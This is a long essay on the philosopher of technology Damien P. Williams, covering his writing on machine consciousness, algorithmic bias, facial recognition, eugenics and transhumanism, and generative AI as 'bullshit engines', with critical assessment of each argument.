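# Damien P. Williams, philosopher of technology: career, research and public role

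## From philosophy and religious studies to Virginia Tech

Damien Patrick Williams is a philosopher of technology who studies how human values, prejudices and religious beliefs enter machines, especially artificial intelligence (AI). He is an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. He mainly argues that AI systems carry the assumptions of the people and institutions behind them, and that marginalized people should lead the design of such systems. He brings religious studies, disability studies and science fiction to questions that computer scientists usually treat as technical. Journalists at WIRED, the Atlantic and the Boston Globe have asked him for comment, and according to his Virginia Tech profile, he has also consulted for Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the think tank New America.

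Williams earned his doctorate in science, technology and society (STS) from Virginia Tech in 2022. The field studies how social life shapes science and technology, and how they shape it in turn. Williams notes on his university page that some people call it "science and technology studies". Two cases from his notes for a 2017 talk, which he posted on his blog A Future Worth Thinking About, illustrate the questions its scholars ask. When people of Asian descent smiled, a Nikon camera displayed a message asking whether someone had blinked, and a motion-tracking camera from HP could not detect black faces. An engineer may treat each case as a fault to repair, while an STS scholar will also ask whose faces the company used for testing and why nobody noticed the problem before the product went on sale.

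Two terms from AI research matter for his later work. A large language model is a system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to give answers people want. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers or society intend. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a common worry behind that effort, which is that sufficiently capable AIs will probably have goals of their own that diverge from human goals in important ways. Williams's first papers on AI instead address what humans would owe to a machine that had a mind.

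### Education and mentors

Williams earned a BA in philosophy at Georgia State University in 2005 and a master's degree in philosophy and religious studies there in 2008. His work dealt with popular culture from the start. He spoke at an academic conference on comics and popular arts about ethical egoism in Mike Carey's comic *Lucifer* (2008), Western esotericism in the modern popular mind (2009) and Jungian psychology in the television series *Dollhouse* (2010).

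He spent the following years as an adjunct lecturer and independent researcher. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency* (2022), he also mentions spells as a watch salesman, a barista and a cheesemonger. He started his blog in 2013, and in 2015 he took over a second site, Technoccult, from Klint Finley. He worked out his ideas in public on these sites before he had a research post, and he credits them with refining the thinking that became the dissertation.

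Williams turned to STS in 2016, when six scholars told him within a short time that his independent research might benefit from the discipline: Langdon Winner, Shannon Conley, Ashley Shew, Joseph Pitt, Matthew Brown and Sabrina Starnaman. Some of them already knew his work well, including Brown, who coordinated the comics conference where Williams had been speaking since 2008. Winner is a political theorist best known for arguing that technical objects can embody political arrangements, which was close to what Williams was already saying about machines and values.

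Williams received a master's degree in STS from Virginia Tech in 2018. That July he became a research assistant on "Disability, Experience, and Technological Imagination", a five-year project that Shew led with a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation. Shew also writes about animals, and in 2018 Williams reviewed her book on animal constructions and technological knowledge under the title "Deleting the Human Clause". Her work on both disability and animals bears on the subject he had brought to Virginia Tech, minds unlike those philosophers usually take as their model.

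### The 2012 paper on created intelligence

In July 2012 Williams, then at Kennesaw State University, presented a poster at a symposium in Birmingham, England, part of a congress for Alan Turing's centenary. David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance organized the symposium. In their foreword to the proceedings, *The Machine Question* (2012), they describe moral concern as a circle that began with "other men" and later took in foreigners, women, animals and the environment. They write that autonomous machines pose the next challenge to this circle.

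Williams's contribution, *Strange Things Happen at the One-Two Point*, approaches that challenge through fiction. He had reworked it from articles he wrote about films and television for a pop-culture website in 2010. The title is a proverb from the board game Go that a cyborg quotes in the series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*. Williams takes it to refer to a combination of factors in which the normal rules no longer apply.

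The paper begins with *Frankenstein*. Williams thinks the real failure in the story is that people make something, pay no attention to their circumstances, and refuse to take responsibility for what they have made, whereas readers usually blame Victor Frankenstein for playing God. Williams then turns to what he calls autonomous created intelligence. Humans want food, shelter, emotional comfort and stability because they are organisms, and a mind without that kind of body might want none of these. Humans would therefore have to recognize such a mind's concerns, then make them intelligible to other humans, and finally build a way of dealing with it that treated human concerns as "co-equal" rather than primary.

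Williams also argues that people resist this because they fear being replaced. That fear leads them to regard robots as tools, and so to assume that a machine cannot have rights or be a conscious mind. Williams says that this begs the question, since nobody has shown that the machine is only a tool. He is right that the argument is circular, but its circularity is no evidence that machine minds are possible, and novels and television can only show how people imagine them. The paper is best read as a conditional argument about the duties humans would have if they ever made such a mind.

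### The SRI workshops

Five years later Williams had the chance to test these ideas on specialists. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, held eight one-week workshops on technology and consciousness in the summer of 2017. Williams (2019) recalls that the philosopher Robin Zebrowski had put his name forward. The participants included neuroscientists, roboticists, logicians, philosophers and scholars of religion, and the aim was to assess whether a machine could be conscious and what would follow if it could. The first and last workshops were general, and the other six each had a theme, such as neuroscience or non-Western perspectives.

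Williams attended throughout, gave three talks and kept the record. In the institute's report, *Technology and Consciousness*, Rushby and Sanchez (2018) thank him for his "scrupulous notes". He later wrote a short overview with John Murray, a program director at SRI and one of the two organizers. In *Technology and Consciousness Workshops (2017)*, Williams and Murray (2020) introduce the series and summarize the basic themes from its early part, leaving the specialized weeks to later papers.

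The SRI report distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be a creature (for example, to smell a rose or be in pain), from intentional consciousness, which is awareness, and perhaps control, of some of one's own mental processes. Rushby and Sanchez point out that duties toward a machine seem to depend on the phenomenal kind, whereas fear of what a machine might do depends on the intentional kind. They add that consciousness may be the wrong thing to fear, because a machine could acquire dangerous abilities without it. Williams's talks were mainly about duties toward machines.

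Williams opened the first talk, "The Minds of Others", by asking the audience how they walked home and where they kept their keys, how they behaved when the police stopped their car, and how many tampons they had packed for the week. Some people can answer such questions readily because they have had to work out the answers to get through the day. He used the questions to introduce standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what people can know and that marginalized people can see things others miss. He then applied this view to machines, arguing that what a machine mind knew, and what it counted as harm, would depend on the kind of mind it was and the values its makers had built in. He imagined such a mind saying "Please Stop Harming Me" and humans replying that, by their own definition of suffering, no harm had occurred.

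The second talk dealt with Daoism, particularly wu-wei, the idea of knowing when not to act. Williams asked whether a machine could understand contentment. At least one discussion group took up the idea and concluded that a conscious machine could be a great service to humanity, "particularly if imbued with Wu-Wei". In the third talk, he drew the series together and advised that before anyone tries to build a conscious machine, "we should first listen to people who are different from us", especially those whom others have systematically kept from speaking.

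After the workshops' week on machine consciousness, one discussion group generally held that it was impossible and another that it was possible. Specialists are still divided. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. He also names prominent theorists, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender, who think it is far off, if possible at all.

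### Who decides what counts as a mind

The SRI work led directly to Williams's best-known early essay, *What It's Like to Be a Bot*, which the online magazine Real Life published in May 2018. It starts from a paper in which Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, because a creature that finds its way by echolocation has a different kind of experience. A human mind in a bat's body would learn only what it is like for a human to inhabit that body. Williams applies this to software, arguing that a being native to digital surroundings, with digital senses, would know the world in a way that humans cannot.

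He then applies the argument to people. No two humans have exactly the same "bodymind", a word he takes from the disability scholar Margaret Price for body and mind as an inseparable pair, so no human fully knows what it is like to be another. His SRI notes contain a good example, although he uses it there for a different purpose. Daniel Kish, blind from birth, crosses streets and rides a bicycle by echolocation, the sense Nagel chose to illustrate how bats differ from humans.

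Williams infers from this variety that no single physical arrangement gives rise to consciousness, so no single test can detect it. His main example is the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. Some humans fail such tests, so a society that made passing them the criterion for personhood would exclude those people. Williams connects this exclusion to eugenics and to the long history of denying personhood to African Americans, indigenous peoples, women and disabled people, among others.

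That argument is stronger against a pass mark than against testing itself. If humans fail a test, failing it cannot prove that a mind is absent, but a battery of different tests might still provide evidence, and several of the SRI groups proposed one. Williams proposes starting from belief. If a bot describes its experience and reactions coherently, he writes, there is "a good chance we're dealing with a mind". Large language models make this criterion hard to defend, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing about feelings and could produce a coherent account of an inner life whether or not they had one.

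Williams developed the historical side of the case in "Consciousness and Conscious Machines: What's At Stake?", which he lists among his publications as part of a March 2019 symposium at Stanford. He treats the definition of consciousness as a matter of power as well as knowledge, because whoever sets it decides who gets moral and legal standing. He draws on the struggles of human groups to be recognized as persons, and on those over animals and other nonhuman systems, to suggest how the recognition of conscious machines is likely to go and which mistakes to avoid. He ends by asking that context and relationships come before any fixed system of rules or tests.

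The history supports a fairly modest conclusion, that people with power have often misjudged who has a mind that matters, and that their confidence was not good evidence that they were right. This is a reason to distrust quick denials that someone has such a mind. It gives little help in deciding any particular case, because the excluded humans were persons, and anyone willing to look could have found plenty of evidence that they were.

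### An objection from human welfare

The most serious objection is that the comparison itself does harm. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, argue that listing slaves, women and "other races" alongside robots degrades the people without raising the status of the robots. In their view, to dehumanize people is to use them as mere instruments, and a robot cannot be dehumanized because it is an instrument and was never human. They add that debates about robot rights draw attention away from the harm actual AI systems do to people through biased decisions, exploited labor and lost privacy. Their named targets are Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who both had papers at the 2012 symposium. The objection also applies to Williams, whose 2018 essay contains such a list and warns that mistreated machine minds might rise up as in a "slave rebellion".

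The two sides disagree even though both hold that minds are embodied and social, and both use Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind person who feels the world at the tip of a cane. Williams uses the cane, along with a spider that thinks with its web, to show that minds reach beyond the skin, and he suggests that bots with cameras and pressure sensors may have a reach of their own. For Birhane and van Dijk, the cane shows that artifacts are parts of human life, not fellow subjects. Their reading of the example is stronger, because the cane and the web each depend on a living user, so neither shows that a subject is using a bot's sensors.

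Williams partly answers this in his writing. In practice he puts people first. He writes in the 2018 essay that "we must start by believing one another" about lived experience, especially those whom others have disregarded. He also sees the danger of misplaced sympathy. He writes that bots "can be made to lie about their experiences", and that the owner of a system that learns to prey on human feeling can use it to exploit people. In his SRI notes he promises to discuss later how to guard against this. One of the workshop groups similarly warned that attributing consciousness too freely could lead people to put equipment ahead of human lives.

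This answers the objection about priorities better than the objection about kinds. Williams shows that humans have been too confident in judging whether others can be wronged, but he never shows that a machine could be. Some recent writers try to avoid the problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that personhood need not depend on consciousness, and considers an AI that is trained on a dead person's data and serves as executor of that person's will. Society might want to hold such a system accountable regardless of what it feels. This approach is of limited use to Williams because the machine in his example asks people to stop hurting it, and that request has moral force only if the machine can be hurt.

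## The 2022 dissertation: belief and prejudice in the making of AI

Williams submitted *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency* in July 2022, with Ashley Shew chairing his committee. His SRI talks had mostly concerned machine minds that nobody has built, but the dissertation is largely about systems already in use. Williams argues over five chapters that people build machines according to the stories they hold about minds and about other people, and that some of those stories are religious or prejudiced. The finished systems operate on the same stories and do the most harm to the people those stories rank lowest. He argues that those people therefore know things designers need to know, and should have authority over what designers make.

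In the foreword, Williams recalls that when he began this work, about fifteen years earlier, programmers were often skeptical of or hostile to the idea that belief could affect code. By 2022 most people had heard of "algorithmic bias". He thinks they had accepted only part of the point, because they still left out religious belief.

### Magic, myth and bound spirits

The first chapter depends on Williams's definitions of magic and myth. He defines magic as a system of belief and practice in which a person tries to change the world through "non-standard" cause and effect. He then widens the definition to cover any case in which symbols, emotions and associations affect the world, such as advertising or a politician's decision to call the estate tax a "death tax". He defines a myth as "an animating narrative which imbues a culture with codes, rules, and meaning". A myth in this sense need not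 be false or religious, and a nation's ideal of freedom can be one.

He next compares AI with the spirits that magicians tried to bind. In one story King Solomon uses a ring and the names of God to trap Asmodai, king of the demons or, in some versions, of the djinn. Williams suggests that a captive djinni grants a wish completely, according to its own understanding of desire, and that the human failed to see what the request involved. People often suppose instead that it twists wishes out of spite. A machine-learning system similarly combines its programmers' preferences with the data they trained it on, and its results may surprise them even though it did what they taught it to do. Williams draws the same lesson from the golem, which its makers built to protect a people and destroy their enemies at any cost.

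The comparison is apt, but an engineer could describe the same failure without mentioning spirits, as a mismatch between the objective and what the designers wanted. Williams makes a stronger claim, that magical and religious beliefs are "fundamental to how these technologies are understood" and to why people make them. His best example is mind uploading, the hope of moving a person's mind into a computer. This requires a mind that can exist apart from its body, an idea Williams traces to René Descartes, a Catholic who believed that the soul was the true thinking part of a person. Researchers who would never speak of souls will discuss transferring "consciousness" to a machine, which Williams calls ensoulment "with extra steps". He also cites the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded a church of AI that has since closed.

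Williams's argument does not depend on whether such beliefs are true. People who hold them have shaped the field byploughing money and attention into their own vision of AI for decades. This is the strongest part of his case, because it identifies a cause that historians could check. It explains the ambition to build a superhuman mind much better than it explains an insurer's claims software, since an insurer can want to cut its payouts without holding any theological beliefs.

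His definition of magic is also broad enough to include advertising, so calling AI magic does little to set it apart. Williams considers a related objection from the scholar of religion Jonathan Z. Smith, who thought that terms such as ritual, sacrifice and prayer could replace "magic". Williams replies that no other word brings together belief, emotion, ritual and hidden influence. This is a fair defense of the word, but it adds no evidence that magical belief shaped any particular machine.

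### How prejudice reaches a face-matching system

In the second chapter, Williams separates bias from prejudice. A bias is a tendency or expectation, and everyone who learns patterns has biases. A bias becomes harmful when people refuse to examine it or when it is bigoted. His remedy is "bracketing", in which researchers identify their own expectations and allow for them. He applies the idea to the SRI workshops, where the 46 attendees included twelve women, six people of color, one person who was hard of hearing and had no interpreter, and no wheelchair users.

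Williams finds many kinds of harmful expectations in technology. Insurance algorithms put the company's costs ahead of patients' health, some automated vehicles fail to recognize wheelchair users as pedestrians, and language software associates "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women. His most detailed example is about race and facial recognition, and it starts with photographic film.

From 1954 Kodak checked its film against a picture of a white woman, the "Shirley Card", and treated her skin tone as normal. Photographers could not reliably take clear pictures of dark-skinned people until the industry had developed techniques for photographing dark wood and dark horses. Digital camera makers carried over the old expectations, which is how Williams explains the HP camera that failed to track a Black face. American police stop and arrest Black people at disproportionate rates, so the mugshot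 databases that facial recognition developers use hold a disproportionate number of Black faces. The software therefore searches for suspects among too many Black faces, using images in which it recognizes those faces poorly. Police watch the people it flags more closely, and the records they make go into the next system. Williams cites a 2018 test in which Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots.

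Williams says that most facial recognition systems learn from mugshots, and he sometimes writes as though they predict who is a criminal. In the Rekognition test, however, the mugshots were the pictures that the software searched, so the test doesn't show which pictures the software learned from. His argument still holds, because software can match an innocent person only to someone in the database. A database with too many Black faces therefore puts innocent Black people at greater risk, whatever pictures the developers used for training.

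Better accuracy would reduce that risk, but Williams does not ask for it. He argues that if police already use a tool mostly against marginalized people, improving it makes it more effective against them. This argument would apply even to software that never made a mistake. But it depends on how police behave, so a reader who trusts the police more than Williams does could accept everything he says about cameras and still want the software fixed.

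Williams had already published an article on the subject in 2020, "Fitting the Description: Historical and Sociotechnical Elements of Facial Recognition and Anti-Black Surveillance", in the Journal of Responsible Innovation. The title alludes to what police say when they stop a Black man who supposedly resembles a suspect. In the dissertation, Williams argues that facial recognition automates this practice. He summarizes his 2020 work as a history of how phrenology and physiognomy, which claimed to read character from the skull and the face, shaped the way Black bodies became data.

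The dissertation extends that history earlier and later. Slave traders weighed and inspected the Africans they transported. Much later, according to Charlton McIlwain's book *Black Software*, IBM helped the US government develop police databases that scored people and places for risk. Clerks typed in officers' paper records, and a "high risk" person in a "low risk" neighborhood drew a larger police response. The police databases are the better evidence for Williams's claim about inheritance, because the old judgments went directly into the new system as data.

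### Eugenics, transhumanism and the "right kind" of person

The third chapter concerns the belief that there is a "right kind" of mind or body. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the United States, institutions sterilized people they judged unfit, and state fairs held "Better Baby" and "Fitter Family" contests. Nazi officials classed some people as "life unworthy of life". Transhumanists believe people should use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. "Supercrip" stories praise disabled people for overcoming their disabilities. In his abstract, Williams sees "a crucial continuity" linking bigotry with eugenics, transhumanism and supercrip stories, and traces them to white supremacist and colonialist myths about whose lives count as "truly human".

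"Continuity" might mean that transhumanists inherited their ideas from eugenicists through particular teachers, books and institutions, or only that the two groups rank people in similar ways, wherever they learned to do so. Williams makes both claims, and they need different evidence.

For the historical claim, Williams relies mainly on Joshua Earle, a colleague at Virginia Tech, who traces a line from animal breeding through forced sterilization to the dream of unlimited bodily modification. Williams says the full history is beyond the scope of the dissertation. The history he tells in most detail is that of the cyborg. Clynes and Kline, two researchers at Rockland State Hospital in New York, coined the word for a human being who could survive in space by regulating the body's own chemistry. The hospital was a mental institution repeatedly accused of abusing its patients. The disability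 scholar Alison Kafer thinks it very likely that the two men's drug research involved experiments on patients against their will. If she is right, a favorite transhumanist image came from a place where doctors had great power over people they had confined, but that would not show that eugenic doctrine passed from the hospital to later transhumanists.

The evidence for shared assumptions is better. Williams reproduces a eugenics poster from 1923 that defines eugenics as "the self direction of human evolution", a phrase that a transhumanist could use today. He also quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The figure makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity that one can add up and compare. Eugenicists relied on a similar idea when they used IQ scores to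 decide who was fit.

People who share an assumption can act on it very differently. Eugenic programs sterilized people by force, but a person can want to live longer or think faster without imposing anything on anyone. Williams reports, citing Earle, that some present-day transhumanists support measures to ensure that "only the best" reproduce or survive, and the charge applies directly to them. But he goes too far when he attributes Kurzweil's framing to "all transhumanists".

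The supercrip claim has the least support, since Williams hardly develops it beyond a passage on cyberpunk fiction. He writes more about engineers who design exoskeletons and similar devices without asking disabled people whether they want them. These engineers do treat the nondisabled body as the goal, which is the assumption he wants to expose.

A related argument later became well known under the acronym TESCREAL, which the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. Williams thanks Gebru in the dissertation's acknowledgements but does not use the acronym. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan quotes Torres describing these beliefs as "a new, secular religion" whose followers hope to build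 heaven in this world. Williams likewise compares belief in the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes or merges with human intelligence, to religious prophecies about the end of the world.

Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan also finds little evidence that these groups act on the extreme thought experiments that alarm Torres.

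Brennan was answering Torres and Gebru, not Williams, and much of the article, such as the part about nuclear war, is irrelevant to the dissertation. The complaint about bundling applies to the phrase "all transhumanists", but the reply about religion does not apply to Williams, because he does not regard religious belief as a defect. He could agree with Brennan that there is nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving the world. He objects to particular beliefs about fitness, minds and perfection, which he says would be harmful whether or not anyone expressed them in terms of souls.

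### Standpoint, intersectionality and shared knowledge

If designers build their own assumptions into machines, other people have to notice them, and in the fourth chapter Williams explains who might and why. He begins from standpoint epistemology, which he had already applied to engineering in "Constructing Situated and Social Knowledge", his chapter in the 2021 volume *Engineering and Philosophy*. There he used questions like those that had opened his first SRI talk. In the dissertation, he asks how long a person can stand, how many exits a building has, and what strategies someone uses to stay out of institutional mental care. Designers work from lived experience too, but because it is their own they tend to mistake it for a neutral view.

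In the foreword, Williams identifies himself as "a queer, neurodivergent Black man" and makes that position part of his method. He asked where conversations about AI most often frustrated him, and treated the frustration as a clue to what they lacked. This is a sensible way to find a research question, and it led him to religion. He still had to argue for his answer, because being frustrated by a conversation doesn't show which side is mistaken.

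He adds intersectionality, the idea that forms of oppression combine, to standpoint. He quotes the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote in 1989 that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An invented example shows why this matters to an engineer. Suppose face-matching software fails for 12% of dark-skinned women and 2% of everyone else, and a company tests it on equal numbers of dark-skinned women, dark-skinned men, light-skinned women and light-skinned men. If the company checks each trait separately, it will find a failure rate of 7% for women and 7% for dark-skinned people. It has to look at both traits together to find the 12% rate.

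The third idea is intersubjective knowledge, which people make and check together. Williams takes it from the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but objects that they imagined an anonymous knower with no particular race, gender or disability. Once he puts those differences back, the three ideas support one another. People in different positions learn different things, no single person can represent a whole group, and people test what they have learned by comparing accounts as equals. Williams says this produces a fuller picture drawn from several positions, but not objectivity in the usual sense.

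Critics say that standpoint theory has no proper account of truth. Williams acknowledges the criticism but does not try to answer it fully. He writes that "many though not all perspectives can be right", and prefers descriptions of the world that help people flourish to those that make it easier to oppress and murder. This moral test cannot settle questions of fact, because a belief that helps people flourish may still be false.

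Williams gives a better answer in the foreword. He says that all people form expectations, look for results that fit them, and set aside those that do not. This loop produces replicable science as well as prejudice and conspiracy theories, and the difference is whether people can recognize and adjust it. On this view, a marginalized group's account, like a scientist's, deserves a serious hearing and is still open to correction.

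### Recommendations, and the problem of disagreement

In the last chapter Williams turns this into policy. He wants the people whom a technology affects most to have power over it, since companies can easily ignore advice. His main proposals are these:

- Companies should appoint experts from marginalized groups to senior posts from which they advise the board directly, and governments should appoint them to regulatory commissions.
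- Companies should open their algorithms to inspection and make them intelligible to the public, and regulators should hold companies accountable for harm.
- Governments should halt or abolish technologies that nobody can make safe, and break up or restructure platforms that have done too much damage.
- Universities should build disability studies, philosophy, sociology and STS into technical training from the start, and should not leave ethics to teachers who trained only in engineering or business.
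- Developers and their funders should change the training data, the design teams, the sources of money and the research questions, because a purely technical fix will reproduce the old values.

Williams points to some early steps in this direction. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data it had collected from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, and to destroy any algorithms derived from it. Chinese regulators had told app makers to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations. Williams also welcomes the appointments of Alondra Nelson to a senior White House science post and Alvaro Bedoya to the Federal Trade Commission. The WW settlement fits his argument best, because it imposed a binding penalty. His proposals about appointments are vaguer, and he does not say how anyone would choose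 the experts or what would happen if a board overruled them.

Williams believes a just form of AI is possible, but adds, "I may be wrong about that". If he is, he wants people to build something else and put those the old systems harmed in charge of it.

His program faces a difficulty when marginalized people disagree with one another, or with him. Williams accepts that some will welcome facial recognition and predictive policing. Drawing on the educator Paulo Freire, he explains that oppressed people can absorb the outlook of their oppressors, and that some feel safer on the side of the powerful. He does not want to force anyone to take part, and he proposes a system whose decisions would avoid harming even those who prefer to leave decisions to others.

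That answer assumes everyone already agrees on what counts as harm. A Black resident who wants police cameras on the street after a burglary is also speaking from lived experience, and if Williams attributed that view to internalized oppression, he would be counting only the testimony that suits him. Medicine raises the same problem. Williams cites Anya Ustaszewski's essay "I don't want to be 'cured' of autism, thanks", while Brennan takes a daily pill for a disease that would otherwise make life "unlivable". Each can be right about their own life, but someone who funds research still has to decide which treatments to pay for. Williams's method of comparing accounts as equals could help if people used it within marginalized groups as well as between those groups and designers. He does not say who would speak for a divided group or how it would reach a decision.

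## At UNC Charlotte: the argument about bias and generative AI

After finishing his doctorate in 2022, Williams joined the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, which announced his post in *Dr. Damien Williams takes up joint appointment in Philosophy and Data Science*. He therefore works partly in data science, a field whose methods he criticizes. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, and Williams turned to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. He sets out most of his argument in a magazine article from 2023 and a book chapter from 2026.

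### "Bias Optimizers"

*Bias Optimizers* came out in the July-August 2023 issue of American Scientist. Williams begins with Word2Vec and GloVe, two language programs from the 2010s. Each turns a word into a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in the training text.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program counts how often four words appear near "he" and near "she" in old letters, and uses the two counts as coordinates. "Man" gets (9, 1), "woman" (1, 9), "doctor" (8, 2) and "nurse" (2, 8). "Woman" is then 1.4 units from "nurse" and 9.9 from "doctor", while "man" is 1.4 units from "doctor" and 9.9 from "nurse". A program that looks for jobs close to "woman" will return "nurse", even though nobody wrote a rule that women cannot be doctors. Real programs use many more coordinates, which makes the association harder to spot.

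Developers need a lot of text, and Williams says they often use what is cheap. His example is a public collection of more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed. Some rated pictures of women and told racist jokes. Large language models learn from far more text and can follow much longer passages, but Williams thinks they have the same problem.

He also expects them to make prejudice worse, and calls the technology "a confirmation bias optimizer". A chatbot gives the answer people are most likely to accept, and people trust it because it came from a computer. They then act on it and write it down, and developers collect the results to train the next system. Copying a bias can also amplify it. To use another invented number, if the old letters call a doctor "he" 70 times in 100, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every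 time, and the next program may learn from that.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested one step of this loop, as the University of Washington reported in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). They asked 528 people to pick job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice strongly favored one race, they followed it about 90% of the time, whichever race it was. People seem to pick up an AI's bias, but the researchers did not test whether their choices make the next AI worse.

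Williams's remedy is "bias bracketing". In his dissertation, bracketing was something researchers did to their own expectations. Here he wants developers to build it into the system, so that it constantly rechecks its associations and looks for alternatives. He admits this would be hard and some bias would always remain. He does not say how the system would distinguish prejudice from fact. In the toy example, a developer could move "nurse" to a point halfway between "man" and "woman", which would suit a hiring tool but mislead a historian studying how people used to write about nurses. Somebody has to decide what the system is for, and Williams would give much of that decision to the people the system is most likely to harm.

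This is also why he thinks a pause on AI development, which some researchers were calling for in 2023, would not be enough. A pause would only delay development, and Williams wants to change what companies build and who decides. He repeats his dissertation's call for openness and regulation, and wants marginalized people to be "design leaders" instead of test subjects. His argument doesn't count against a pause itself, since the reforms he wants take time. It also doesn't address people who want a pause because they fear losing control of more powerful systems.

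### Winner, Moses and Facebook

Williams widened the argument in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, his chapter in *Arrangements of Power*, a 2026 collection on the legacy of Langdon Winner. Winner had encouraged him to take up STS, and Williams takes his first premise from Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which argues that people build their ideas of good and bad into the things they make. Winner's best-known example is the overpasses built by Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks in the mid-twentieth century. Moses built the overpasses on his parkways too low for buses. Poor New Yorkers, many of them Black or Puerto Rican, relied on buses, so on Winner's account the overpasses helped keep them away from the beach.

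Some critics of this story say that buses could reach Jones Beach by other routes, and others say that Moses probably did not intend the bridges to be racist. Williams replies that people build their values into things "consciously or unconsciously". This is a good answer to the point about intention, and he needs one, because Williams himself says that Moses also wanted to keep trucks from spoiling the scenery. It does not answer the point about routes. If buses could get to the beach another way, the overpasses excluded fewer people than Winner supposed, whatever Moses intended. But the premise does not depend on the New York example, since a camera that cannot track a Black face fails Black users whatever its makers intended.

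Williams's own example, Facebook, is weaker. He traces the harm that social media does to girls and young women back to Facemash, a site for rating people's looks, which he says Mark Zuckerberg made with the Winklevoss twins in 2004. But Zuckerberg made Facemash in 2003 without the twins, who had a separate project and later sued him over Facebook. Even with the history corrected, the inference would not hold, because a site with an innocent origin could do the same harm if it ranked posts by how much attention they attracted.

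Software also differs from bridges because it keeps changing. In the same volume, Longo and Coeckelbergh's *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (2026) points out that social media algorithms are constantly recalibrating, so their politics are less settled than those of a fixed object. Companies retrain and replace language models too, so evidence of prejudice in one model may not hold for its successor.

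### Bullshit and reliability

Williams's next premise is about truth and draws on *On Bullshit* (2005), in which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars must have some belief about the facts to lead people away from them, whereas bullshitters tell a story without caring whether it is true.

Williams applies this to language models. He argues that because developers train a model to produce the response that people are statistically most likely to accept, its true and invented answers come from the same process. Making things up, which engineers call "hallucinating", is therefore not a malfunction, and developers can reduce it but never remove it. He calls such models "bullshit engines". When he asked Google's Bard for ten wild mushrooms to forage, with recipes, it identified some correctly but described toxic species as edible and added tasting notes.

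The label fits poorly because Frankfurt was describing a speaker's attitude, and Williams says that these systems cannot care about facts at all. A thermometer cannot care about facts either, but people trust it because somebody has checked it against known temperatures. Whether a system cares about truth is a separate question from how often it is right, which has to be measured. Williams's account of training also allows truth to play a part, since he says that human graders tell a model whether its answer is right. Their marks reward accuracy when they know the answer, but may reward whatever sounds convincing when they don't.

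He has a stronger case when he says that fabrication will never stop completely, because a system that writes freely can always write something false. He adds that the heads of Google, Apple and OpenAI have admitted this, but gives no source. The practical importance of the problem depends on whether false answers are caught before people rely on them.

In mathematics, software can check a model's reasoning. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for transforming a space, in this case an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every such operator maps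 some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude's paper constructs one that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds, so it made no difference whether the model cared about truth, but a forager who asks a chatbot about mushrooms has no such protection.

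The same result also counts against Williams's claim that AI systems, because they learn from past data, are "fundamentally not suited" to teaching people what might be. No training text contained a correct answer to the invariant subspace problem, because nobody had one. A system can learn from old mathematics and still produce something new, as mathematicians do.

However, Williams is thinking mainly of society. He says that AI can show how people thought about race, gender and sexuality until about 2021, but not how things ought to be in ten years. A proof has no bearing on that. Old text cannot settle what people should value, and a model built to give the most acceptable answer may well repeat whatever view was common when people wrote the text. His claim holds for values, and he should have limited it to them.

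### Who sets the terms, and whose values

Williams thinks people keep adopting these systems despite their flaws partly because of "paradigmatic capture", in which companies gain control over how everyone else thinks about a technology. They present AI as inevitable, so that the only question left is who builds it first, and Americans hear that China will win if American companies slow down. He thinks the name "artificial intelligence" also helps, because it lets a company claim that its product is very powerful and that the company cannot be responsible for what the product does.

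His best evidence is about watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as machine-generated. AI companies had said this was infeasible, but Williams cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had a working system, which identified the company's own output with 99.9% accuracy unless someone had heavily edited it. The exception is important because people who want to hide their use of AI can edit the text. Even so, the case is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company says a safeguard is impossible.

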